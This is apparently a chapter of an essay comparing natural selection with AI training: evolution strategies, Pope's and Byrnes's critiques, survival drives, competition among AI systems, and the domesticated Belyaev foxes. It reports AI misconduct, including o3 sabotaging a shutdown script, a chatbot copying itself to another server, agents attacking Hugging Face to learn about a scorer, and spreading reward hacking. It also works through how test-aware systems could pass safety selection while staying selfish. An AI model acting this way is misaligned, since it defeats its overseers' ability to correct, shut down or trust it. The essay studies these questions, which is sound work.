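Much of the disagreement comes from people scoring different things over different periods.

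| What one scores | Until about 1800 | Since the 1960s | Later centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gene's share of the gene pool | Genes behind hunger, lust and parental love spread | Genes that happen to go with larger families gain on the rest | Depends on how long the same genes stay favoured |
| An individual's offspring, compared with what he or she could raise | Often close to what food and disease allowed | Far below it in rich countries | May recover if the wish for children is heritable |
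| The size of the species | Growth to about one billion | Growth from about three billion to more than eight | The United Nations expects a peak in the 2080s, then a slow decline |

Cannell judges the species by its success up to the present, and by that measure he is right. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with individuals in the modern world, where the gap between evolution's goal and human behavior is large. Someone forecasting a thousand years ahead might side with either, depending on what they expect of heredity and culture and whether they think people will survive that long.

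The row on individuals matters most for the product comparison, because the comparison's second premise is about what particular people aim at. The size of the species is a poor measure of those aims. Suppose a developer trained a medical assistant and got a system that people copied onto every computer in the world, but that cared little about patients. The system would be a great success by Cannell's measure, but it would not be what the developer wanted.

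## How far AI training resembles natural selection

The product comparison depends on one similarity between gradient descent and natural selection, that both keep whatever inner workings produce high-scoring behaviour, regardless of what those workings aim at. Both processes raise a score through many small changes without looking ahead. But they differ in what they change, how much information each step provides and whether anyone directs them. Some critics think a person's learning over a lifetime resembles AI training more closely than evolution does.

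| | Natural selection | A human lifetime | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A genome, which grows a brain | Connections between brain cells | The network's own parameters |
| Information gained per step | Probably a few bits per generation, perhaps thousands with sex | Unknown, but over a very large number of steps | A slope for every parameter from each batch of data |
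| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | Reward circuits that evolution built, and to some extent parents and teachers | Developers, through the data and the scoring |
| How the environment is chosen | Nobody chooses it | Partly by family and culture, partly by the learner | Developers choose it and can change it |
| What comes out | A newborn with drives and an ability to learn | An adult with knowledge and values | A network that people can copy and retrain |

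Natural selection adjusts brains only indirectly, through the genomes that build them, and each brain then learns. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much.

Natural selection also accumulates information slowly. If each couple has 16 children and two survive to breed, selection keeps one child in eight, which provides at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3). Sexual reproduction can raise this limit. In a simplified model by the physicist David MacKay, a sexual population gains roughly as many bits per generation as the square root of the genome's length, or about 10,000 bits for a genome of length 100 million. By contrast, gradient descent computes a slope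 for each of billions of parameters from every batch of text.

The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning on long tasks. If a system works for an hour and receives only a pass or a fail, that result carries at most one bit of information. Gradient descent can still make every step of a successful attempt more likely, but the score doesn't show which steps mattered.

### Averaging random variants

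There is a precise mathematical link between the two processes. Evolution strategies (ES) are training methods that make random variants of a system, score them, and use the scores to decide how to change it. The earliest version, from the 1960s, made one variant at a time and kept it if it beat its parent. The modern version combines all the variants into one update. If θ stands for the parent's parameters, it creates N variants θ + σε₁, θ + σε₂ and so on, where each ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. If Rᵢ is the score of variant i, then

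estimated slope = (1/(Nσ)) · Σ Rᵢεᵢ

and the parent moves a small distance in that direction.

This works because, for small σ, each variant's score is close to R(θ) + σεᵢ × slope. Multiplying each score by its εᵢ and averaging over many variants removes the first term, because the noise averages zero, and turns the second into σ × slope, because the squared noise averages 1. Dividing by σ gives the slope without the need to calculate a derivative.

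For example, a system with one parameter, θ, might have a score of −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. With σ = 0.5, one variant has noise of +1 and another has noise of −1. The parameter then moves by 0.1 times the estimated slope.

| | Parent at θ = 1 | Parent at θ = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's score | −4 | −0.01 |
| Score of the higher variant | −2.25 | −0.16 |
| Score of the lower variant | −6.25 | −0.36 |
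| Estimated slope | (−2.25 + 6.25) ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 4 | (−0.16 + 0.36) ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 0.2 |
| New θ | 1.4 | 2.92 |
| New score | −2.56 | −0.0064 |

Both estimates equal the true slope because the score is a parabola and the two variants are symmetrical. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in general, the method follows the slope of a smoothed score, which is the average score of all the variants around the parent.

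In the right-hand column, both variants do worse than their parent, but the parent still improves, because the higher variant does less badly than the lower one. Natural selection would have left the population at 2.9 if unchanged copies of the parent had competed with the two variants, because the copies would have beaten both.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found the same thing in real training runs. They used evolution strategies to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 variants per step. Partway through, almost every variant scored below its parent, yet the parent kept improving. Smaller noise produced variants that did beat the parent, but training went worse because chance fluctuations in the score obscured the differences between variants. Moving a short way toward the single best variant also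 worked less well than averaging all 30. Evolution strategies, despite their name, therefore learn from low-scoring variants as well as high-scoring ones.

### When selection follows the slope

Ordinary selection keeps or loses whole variants, but under strong assumptions it too follows the slope on average. Suppose mutations raise or lower a trait by 0.01 with equal probability, and that selection keeps 51 per cent of the helpful ones and 49 per cent of the harmful ones. The average change per mutation is then 0.5 × 0.01 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 0.0001 in the helpful direction. If fitness rose twice as steeply and the percentages became 52 and 48, the average change would double. With many traits, the average change points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest, provided that:

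- the fitness of each genome stays fixed;
- traits vary continuously, and mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction;
- the fitter of two variants is always more likely to survive;
- each mutation spreads or disappears before the next arrives, or sex mixes mutations so thoroughly that each succeeds or fails separately.

None of these is quite true of real populations. A hawk's fitness depends on how many other hawks there are. DNA consists of discrete letters, and a single mutation can disable a gene. Some mutations are much more common than others, which biases evolution toward them. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to spread together, so a harmful gene can spread along with a useful neighbour. And a trait doesn't evolve without inherited variation in the population, however steep the fitness gradient.

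Even where all the assumptions hold, gradient descent and selection match only in their average direction. Randomness in gradient descent comes mainly from which training examples are in each batch, and one example can shift many parameters in a coordinated way. In this model of selection, randomness comes from mutation and luck, and it shifts each trait separately.

It is also easy for a process to match gradient descent this loosely, because any method that can only compare a system with slightly altered copies of itself has little information beyond the local slope. One reader who answered a question from CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* preferred to compare gradient descent to a swimming bacterium. *E. coli* tumbles at random but swims straight for longer when the water is getting richer in food, so it drifts toward food.

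The mathematics therefore supports only the weakest form of the product comparison's premise, that both processes keep changes that raise the score, regardless of why they raise it. It gives no reason to think that the two processes would produce similar inner workings.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Until recently, most researchers assumed that evolution strategies (ES) could not train networks with billions of parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They needed only 30 variants per step, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 66.8 per cent accuracy with ES and at most 54.2 per cent with GRPO (Group Relative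 Policy Optimization), a standard form of reinforcement learning that strengthens answers that score above their group's average.

They also compared how models trained with the two methods exploit a bad score. They trained a model to answer briefly, scoring it only on how close the length of its answer was to that of the shortest correct one. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to print meaningless symbols of about the right length, unless there was a large enough penalty on KL divergence from the original model. With ES, the model never printed such symbols, even without the penalty, and it reached similar scores.

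Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because ES rewards a neighbourhood of models rather than a single one. A trick that works only at one exact parameter setting does badly when noise changes the parameters, so neighbouring models score low and the average parameter setting moves elsewhere. Something similar happens in biology. In 2001 Claus Wilke, Charles Ofria and colleagues reported that, at high mutation rates, digital organisms that copied themselves slowly could displace faster ones if their mutants were less likely to be defective.

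However, the evidence for less hacking is thin. It comes from one task and one model, with four runs at each setting, and Qiu and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for their explanation. Smoothing also would not help against a trick that works over a wide range of settings, such as a general habit of flattery.

Later studies have mostly tested accuracy and side effects rather than hacking, with mixed results. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO beat ES in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points. They also found that a model trained on Countdown with ES gradually got worse at a test of common sense, ending about 10 per cent below its best, while one trained with GRPO did not.

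*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports more favourable accuracy results for ES but confirms that ES changes far more of the network. After training on four tasks in turn, the ES model's parameters had moved 94 times as far from the original as the GRPO model's. Most of the ES model's movement was a random walk in directions that made no difference to the task. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with ES and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Qiu and colleagues had reported that ES kept models closer to their original behaviour, but Hoy and colleagues conclude that this advantage is not universal.

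Researchers disagree about how much the random movement matters. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that it makes plain ES ineffective and unstable for large models, and that ES should search a much smaller set of promising directions. Dailey and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Qiu, calculate that their 7-billion-parameter model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one, but find that it tolerates this surprisingly well. Ba and colleagues find that only the larger changes contribute to the gains, and attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made the method about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models at large population sizes, so more evidence will probably follow soon.

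These experiments come closest to a direct comparison because both methods train the same model on the same score. The methods reached similar accuracy by making very different changes to the model, with different side effects. Since changing only the training method can do this, people should be careful about predicting a network's flaws from those of animals, which differ from networks in nearly every other way too. The more evolution-like method was also not clearly worse. In some tests it did more damage to what the score didn't measure, but in another it exploited the score less.

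### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the comparison fails at a more basic level. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he describes evolution as working on two levels. Animals learn throughout their lives, then die and lose everything they learned. Selection then slightly changes the genes of the next generation. It therefore tunes the learning process, including what the brain finds rewarding, but not the mind that results. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the network that people will use.

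Pope disputes the usual account, in which evolution trained humans on the savannah and then deployed them in cities, where they went wrong. He objects that nobody alive today learned anything on the savannah. A child who grows up with ice cream comes to like it by trying it and finding it rewarding. In his terms, savannah dwellers and city dwellers are the results of two training runs on different data, so the difference in their behaviour is not evidence of what one trained system does when conditions change. He adds that evolution could not step in when somebody learned the wrong lesson, whereas developers can inspect a model, change its data and train it again.

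He is right about ice cream, or at least about the liking for a particular dessert, but contraception fits his account less well. The pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and within a few years millions of women were taking it. They had learned most of what they knew about sex and family life before the pill existed. A new option was enough to separate sex from childbearing in people who were already adults, and the product comparison predicts a similar separation in an AI that gains new options after training.

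Some human wants don't come from learning. Newborn babies respond with pleasure to sugar before they could have learned what it is good for. Where a want is largely innate, evolution did more than set up a learning process, so the older comparison between AI training and evolution still partly holds.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares popularized the phrase "sharp left turn" in 2022 for a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly begin to generalize to many new fields, but whatever kept it aligned does not. People who expect this often point to humans, who changed little for a very long time and then, quickly by evolutionary standards, built cities and rockets while losing interest in reproductive fitness.

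Pope attributes humans' rapid progress to culture, not to a sudden large improvement in their brains. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, in the time genes make one. In most animals, death wipes out nearly all of this learning. Once people could teach their children, some of it survived. If as little as one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

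Pope argues that to repeat this, developers would have to build a learner inside their training process with its own criterion that makes no mention of what they want, give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers can learn nothing from the explosions. It would also be a poor use of money. One well-known method with an inner learner used 10 to 40 times as much computing in the inner loop as in the outer one, and later researchers removed almost all of the inner part and got about the same performance.

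His figures are rough, because some of what a person learns, such as where she left her keys, is of little use to her grandchildren. The larger difficulty is explaining what made culture possible. Chimpanzees also learn techniques from one another, such as cracking nuts with stones, but these hardly accumulate. Human brains had to change first, perhaps gradually and only slightly. If so, a smooth improvement in one ability crossed a threshold and produced an abrupt change in results. A reader of Pope's essay raised the related problem that humans made another leap much later, once enough people with modern minds lived together. Culture may explain this leap too, since more people have more ideas to pass on, but the leap suggests that there can be more than one threshold.

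Pope's best answer to this is that AI has no billionfold store of wasted learning that could be put to use. He does not rule out very fast progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather their own training data. He considers the second riskier because it could shift a system's values away from human ones. He thinks both would be less abrupt than the jump in human capabilities and would leave time for experiments.

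The other half of the sharp left turn, the failure of alignment, needs separate evidence. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, and expects none of the 88 pairs to conflict disastrously. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback should still work on a model whose developers used a better ratio of data to parameters. His expectation is reasonable, and he urges researchers to test it. But most of the advances on his list make training cheaper or more efficient, so they provide little evidence about whether alignment would hold in a system that becomes able to do things its trainers can't check.

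### Learning inside a chain of reasoning

Pope's examples come from the time of GPT-4. Reasoning models, which came later, may bring back the two levels. Such a model can write a very long chain of intermediate steps, trying one approach and switching to another when the first fails, before gradient descent next updates the model's weights. If the training score depends only on the final answer, nobody directly supervises those steps.

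Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, had proposed a mapping of this kind for language models in general. He compares gradient descent to evolution because both are slow, need enormous amounts of experience and can wipe out old skills while adding new ones. He compares human learning to what a model picks up from the text in front of it, which is quick and needs only an explanation or a few examples. He admits that the match is imperfect, since large models have more parameters than human DNA has bases, and a model at the start of a conversation already knows far more than a baby.

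A chain of reasoning only partly resembles a human life. Gradient descent can change how likely each step in a chain is, whereas selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. A model also begins each chain with everything it learned in training, including a great deal about human values, while a baby's brain begins with much less. If each token counts as one step, Pope's 1.2 billion updates are about 12,000 times as many steps as a chain of 100,000 tokens.

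Pope's argument now looks weakest on how AIs pass on knowledge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left behind messages and reporting programs that later agents could use without any change to their parameters, which is roughly what Pope means by culture. They passed on only a few days' worth of notes about one test, which is nothing like the human leap. But OpenAI did not intend this transfer, and while nobody noticed it, it met Pope's third condition, a lack of supervision.

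Developers also give agents written memory because it is useful. A system that builds on its own notes for months would resemble human culture more closely than GPT-4 did. The danger would depend on whether people read the notes and can act on them.

### Byrnes's two gaps

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with Pope that evolution mostly shaped a learning process, but he is less reassured by this. In his analogy, evolution corresponds to the people who design an AI system, the brain's reward system and the learning it drives correspond to training, and adult humans correspond to trained AIs.

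To illustrate this, he replaces evolution with an intelligent designer who, 100,000 years ago, wants people to have high fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, pain so that they avoid injuries, and pleasure in sweet food so that they eat enough. She tests her design on the savannah, makes some adjustments, and leaves. When she comes back, people are exploring imaginary worlds in video games, planning their lives by the position of Jupiter, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. She would have struggled to predict this, even though each of her choices was sensible.

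People's values can differ from what would bring them the most reward. A woman who has never tried heroin may refuse it, although it would probably stimulate her brain's reward system more than anything else in her life. People's values can also differ from what evolution selected for, as when a couple decide to have no children. Similarly, an AI system's values can differ from whatever would score highest in training and from what its designers intended.

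One gap can offset the other. The woman who refuses heroin is probably better off by the designer's standard than if she had pursued reward for its own sake. Turner makes the same point with the robot and the trash.

Some critics accept this mapping but expect the second gap to be much smaller for AI, because developers choose the data and can reward particular actions, while the designer in the story never sees what her people learn from day to day. She also leaves for 100,000 years. Byrnes includes this absence because he expects people eventually to let AIs act and invent things without detailed approval. If that happens, developers may have few chances to correct unexpected behavior, though they will have many if he is wrong.

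In the discussion that CuriousApe11 started, Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to an older one about human nature. Tooby and Cosmides, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker, give innate mechanisms a larger role and learning a smaller one, and Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view. How much of a desire is innate may vary from one desire to another. A taste for sugar appears at birth. Loyalty to a football club doesn't, although it may depend on an innate wish to belong. Evolution is a reasonable analogy for AI training when the desire is like the taste for sugar, but childhood is a better one when it is like loyalty to a club.

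Byrnes still accepts one lesson that people draw from evolution, which is that a system trained on a reward will not necessarily adopt that reward as its goal, or even know what the reward is, but he thinks other examples would show this equally well.

### The genome bottleneck

Critics usually cite the differences between evolution and training as reasons to worry less. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite one difference, the small size of the genome, as a reason to worry more, because they think it helped to make people kind and honest.

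The argument starts from the fact that human ancestors did better when others regarded them as good friends. They could look like good friends by being good friends or by pretending, but pretending required knowing when a lie would succeed, who might find out and what would happen if they did. Selection could encode only a small number of instructions, too few for a complete guide to lying. Ancestors also needed to seem honest long before they were clever enough to judge when lying was safe. Genes for really caring about friends and honesty were a simpler solution, so selection sometimes favoured them.

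Gradient descent can store far more separate patterns for separate conversations than natural selection could store in a genome, so it relies less on a simple disposition that covers them all. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even an AI trained in an exact copy of the ancestral environment would probably not turn out like a human. They add that few animals did either. Male lions, for example, routinely kill other males' cubs. They also don't expect a model to become friendly by imitating friendly people in text, just as predicting what a drunk person will say doesn't make the predictor drunk.

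The size of the genome limits innate drives much more than it limits what people learn. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, and most people have learned in some detail how to lie by the time they leave school. They are still honest with their friends at least much of the time. If learning accounts for a good part of that honesty, as Pope's view implies, the size of the genome explains less of it. The argument also removes only one route to honesty, since developers can reward honest answers directly, which evolution could not do. This works only where developers can tell which answers are honest.

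Experiments on language models give some support to both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a network to learn separate rules for separate situations, and the GPT-4o model that misbehaved mainly when asked to format its answers as code roughly fits that expectation. But the misconduct in Anthropic's reward hacking study spread well beyond the programming tasks. Gradient descent produced something broader and simpler than a narrow habit of cheating on tests, even though such a habit would have earned the same score and the network had plenty of room to store one. The success of inoculation prompting in that study also suggests the same training method can lead to quite different general dispositions, depending on details that developers control.

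## Evolved drives, domestication and competition among AI systems

Yudkowsky and Soares treat evolution as a warning, but some scientists find it reassuring. They argue that the humanlike drive to survive comes from natural selection, which no machine has been through. Boudry (2026) observes in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* that many science-fiction nightmares feature machines with this drive. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills astronauts to protect itself and then begs the survivor not to switch it off.

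The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this case in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but the goal itself has to come from elsewhere. On their account, intelligence and a survival instinct evolved together in animals, but an AI can be intelligent without having that instinct. Even intelligent animals do not always want to dominate. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

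The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He compares the fear of clever machines to a worry that jets will one day swoop in and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. He argues that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, cartoon creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

They are right that intelligence does not by itself produce ambition. But a language model learns from the writing of humans, who did evolve, so it can pick up their fear of death without having evolved itself. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, regards scheming learned this way as only the appearance of deception, because the system has no interests of its own, though he grants that the appearance can be worrying enough. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, also noted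 that no program had yet made a move toward taking over the lab. Agents have since attacked Hugging Face, but they did so to get information about a scorer rather than to gain power.

### Reasons to survive without an instinct

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) explains why an AI might protect itself even if it has no evolved instinct to do so. A robot that has to deliver medicine cannot deliver it after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, because it can do more with them, and to keep its goal, because it will probably fail to deliver the medicine if someone gives it a different one. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point, arguing that systems with very different final goals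 would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton makes this argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He had told an audience that chatbots "want to survive like we do", citing a test in which a chatbot worked out how to copy itself to another server. The testers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. When the magazine's reporter asked Hinton whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realize that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

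This reply assumes that the AI pursues results beyond its next action, recognizes that being switched off would affect them, and considers ways to prevent that. A chess program does none of this, because it only searches for moves on the board, and nothing on the board represents its power supply. The reply also assumes that the AI has no stronger reason to accept shutdown, such as a goal of doing what its operators want. Boudry objects that most stories of AI domination assume autonomous agents with unitary goals, which current systems only partly resemble.

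Resistance also has to be worth the risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that operators will switch an AI off before it finishes a task. If it resists, they will certainly switch it off if they notice, and otherwise it will finish. Resisting then helps only if the chance that they notice is below 10 per cent. The same goal can therefore lead a weak system to comply and a strong one to resist, as in Alexander's cancer story.

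In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested this with simple mathematics problems. It warned models that asking for the next problem would start a script that shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made it explicit that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some other models interfered despite clear instructions. As Omohundro would expect, most of o3's behaviour looks more like removing an obstacle to its task than like a fear of death, although a habit of getting round obstacles would look the same.

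### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputes the first step of the reassuring argument. He argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection after all, because developers and users compete. The biologist Richard Lewontin had set out three conditions that together suffice for natural selection, and none of them requires DNA.

| Lewontin's condition | How Hendrycks thinks AI will meet it |
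|---|---|
| Variation: individuals differ | Companies, armies and private users adapt AI agents to different purposes |
| Inheritance: descendants resemble their predecessors | Developers modify earlier models, reuse their designs and data, or train new models to imitate them |
| Differential success: some variants spread more than others | People adopt and copy the AIs that are cheaper, more accurate or harder to do without |

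An AI will be more likely to spread if it is useful or just seems useful. Hendrycks imagines two AIs. One is easy to deactivate, and the other is so integrated into daily operations that its owner cannot easily remove it. The second is more likely to last, whether or not it has a goal of surviving. He also compares an AI that never breaks the law with one that will break it if it can avoid getting caught. The second has all the first one's options and more, so it will tend to earn more for its owner.

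Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they spread an AI's own information while harming others, whatever the AI intends. In nature, altruism mostly benefits relatives or partners who can return a favour. People will not be the AIs' relatives, and would have little to offer systems that surpassed them at everything. He also does not expect caution to prevail when rivals compete. In his example, leaders who estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons and a 100 per cent chance of losing a war without them might well accept the risk.

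The elephants are a difficulty for him too. Selection shaped the females as well as the males, so it does not always favour a will to dominate. It favours whatever helps in the circumstances, which for AI systems means whatever their buyers, developers and regulators reward.

### Guided and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They point out that dog breeding also meets them and has produced many meek and obedient animals. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that selection will act on AI, but he bases his expectation of selfishness on the narrower case of blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

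Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development is far from the standard Darwinian case in most of them. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, they sometimes replace a whole design at once, and they borrow from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, they choose which systems to keep.

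Biologists usually judge whether animals are domesticated by who controls their reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so by this standard they are only partly domesticated. AI systems remain domesticated as long as people decide which ones to copy and release. Systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power would be feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. They also warn that domesticated AI could be dangerous too, since an army could select AIs for their ability to kill.

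Hendrycks had already considered the distinction and found it unhelpful, because competition largely determines a company's choice when it picks the most profitable AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also favour safety. Airlines publish their safety records because passengers care about them, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison is weaker when the people harmed are not the customers. Someone who buys a ruthless trading agent, for example, may profit while strangers bear the loss.

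The disagreement depends on whether inspectors can remove law-breaking AI agents fast enough to offset the advantage they gain by breaking the law. Suppose 10 per cent of the agents in a market break the law when they can get away with it, and that this makes them spread 5 per cent faster than the others in each round of copying. They will make up half the market after about 45 rounds. If inspectors find and remove a tenth of them in every round, their share falls, because 1.05 × 0.9 is less than 1. Removing about 5 per cent per round is enough to keep their share constant. But if the law-breakers spread 50 per cent faster, inspectors would have to remove a third of them per round.

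Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers do not fully understand how it works. They answer that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genes. But guided selection has sometimes produced harmful results that nobody wanted, even when the organism was not selfish. In the 1960s, American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps, and then withdrew it because it contained too much of a natural poison.

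### How much guidance there is in 2026

People still decide which major AI systems to train and release, so by the usual test these systems are domesticated. But a developer can control which models survive without knowing which traits it is favouring.

OpenAI's GPT-4o is an example from the market. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Before the release, OpenAI had given more weight to the approval of users who tried the update than to the doubts of some expert testers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August, but restored it for paying customers after users who had grown attached to it protested. It was retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' affection had kept the model available for longer, much as Hendrycks predicted, without any planning by the model. But OpenAI corrected the worst of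 the flattery and kept control of the model throughout, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

Developers' guidance is weaker when one model learns from another's output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. A developer who read every line of such data would not have seen what the new model was learning from it. The effect depended on both models having the same starting point, but developers often train new versions on the output of closely related ones.

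AI systems also help build their successors, including by doing much of the programming. People can still check the record of changes, which is how developers discovered that the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector had been disabled, but this gets harder as the number of changes grows. Boudry and Friederich argue that if AIs took over the whole process, selection would still not be blind, because the AIs would plan it. That may be true, but guidance by AIs is much less reassuring than guidance by people, because it serves human interests only if the AIs already have that goal.

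### Dogs

In January 2026 a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares proposed selective breeding as a better model for AI training than natural selection. Breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the traits they reward. The critic therefore thinks asking whether dogs do what breeders wanted makes more sense than asking whether they maximize their fitness. By that standard dogs have turned out fairly well. They have lower baseline stress hormone levels than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The critic expects training to do better than breeding because gradient descent is more precise and a network can represent a concept such as human welfare.

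Wolves became dogs at least 14,000 years ago, probably without much human planning. Wolves that tolerated people may have found more food near their camps. Most modern breeds are less than two centuries old, and their breeders often cared more about looks than temperament. In 2022 Kathleen Morrill and colleagues published a survey of the owners of more than 18,000 dogs, along with DNA from about 2,000 of the dogs. They found that breed explained only about 9 per cent of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs.

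Breeding for looks has also had side effects. Most bulldog puppies are now born by caesarean section, because their heads are too large for their mothers' hips. Dogs as a whole are friendly, but by one widely used estimate they bite about 4.5 million people a year in the United States, and roughly a fifth of the bites need medical attention.

The January 2026 proposal concedes that a superintelligent dog might love its owners yet decide to replace humanity with beings who would play with it more. Real dogs never face that choice, so breeders have not selected for how they would make it.

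### The Russian foxes

The clearest test of breeding for friendliness began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started selecting silver foxes at a farm near Novosibirsk. He began with 30 males and 100 females, most from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment and described its first forty years in 1999.

The researchers tested each cub every month by offering it food while trying to stroke it. They graded the foxes at seven or eight months, and usually let no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed. They did not train the foxes and kept human contact brief, so any change in behaviour would come mainly from inheritance. By the sixth generation they had to add a new top grade for cubs that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. This grade included 18 per cent of cubs in the tenth generation, 35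 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after thirty to thirty-five generations and about 45,000 foxes. From about 1970 the institute also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became very aggressive. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome depends on what breeders want.

The friendly foxes also changed in ways nobody had selected for. After twelve generations, their stress hormones had fallen to slightly more than half the level in unselected foxes. Trut reports that unusual coats and tails also became more common.

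| Trait | Friendly foxes | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White star on the head | 12.4% | 0.71% |
| Tail curled in a circle | 9.4% | 0.83% |
| Short tail | 0.14% | 0.002% |
| Floppy ears | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Fewer than one in 400 of the selected foxes kept floppy ears, hardly more than among unselected foxes, and most had no white star. Popular accounts often give the mistaken impression that the foxes turned into dogs, floppy ears included.

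Researchers also disagree about how much of the change began in Novosibirsk. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show tame foxes there, some with white patches. Lord and colleagues concluded that several of the famous traits existed before Belyaev began, and that they could have become more common by chance in a small breeding population. Trut and two colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes' tameness was very different from that of the foxes they had bred. Trut had acknowledged in 1999 that the founders were tamer than wild foxes.

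The dispute is mostly about the spots and tails. The rise in friendliness is much better established, because the researchers selected for it directly and recorded it in each generation. Consistent selection can therefore make an animal friendlier to people within a few decades. The foxes' side effects were mostly harmless, unlike the lameness and hunger of fast-growing chickens.

### When the animal understands the breeder

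Belyaev's method depended on the foxes being unaware of what the test was for. A cub that hated people could not work out that licking the experimenter's hand for a few months would allow it to breed. Breeders are also far more intelligent than their animals and see most of the behaviour that matters to them. AI developers may not have these advantages over the systems they train.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions of a system, of which 100 would act selfishly if they got the chance. Eighty of these also act selfishly in tests, while the other 20 recognize tests and behave well in them. If a test catches 90 per cent of the 80, the developer removes 72 versions and leaves 28 selfish ones among 928, or 3 per cent. A second round leaves about 21, including all 20 that recognize tests. Further rounds of the same test would not remove any of those 20, even if the developer discarded every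 version that failed.

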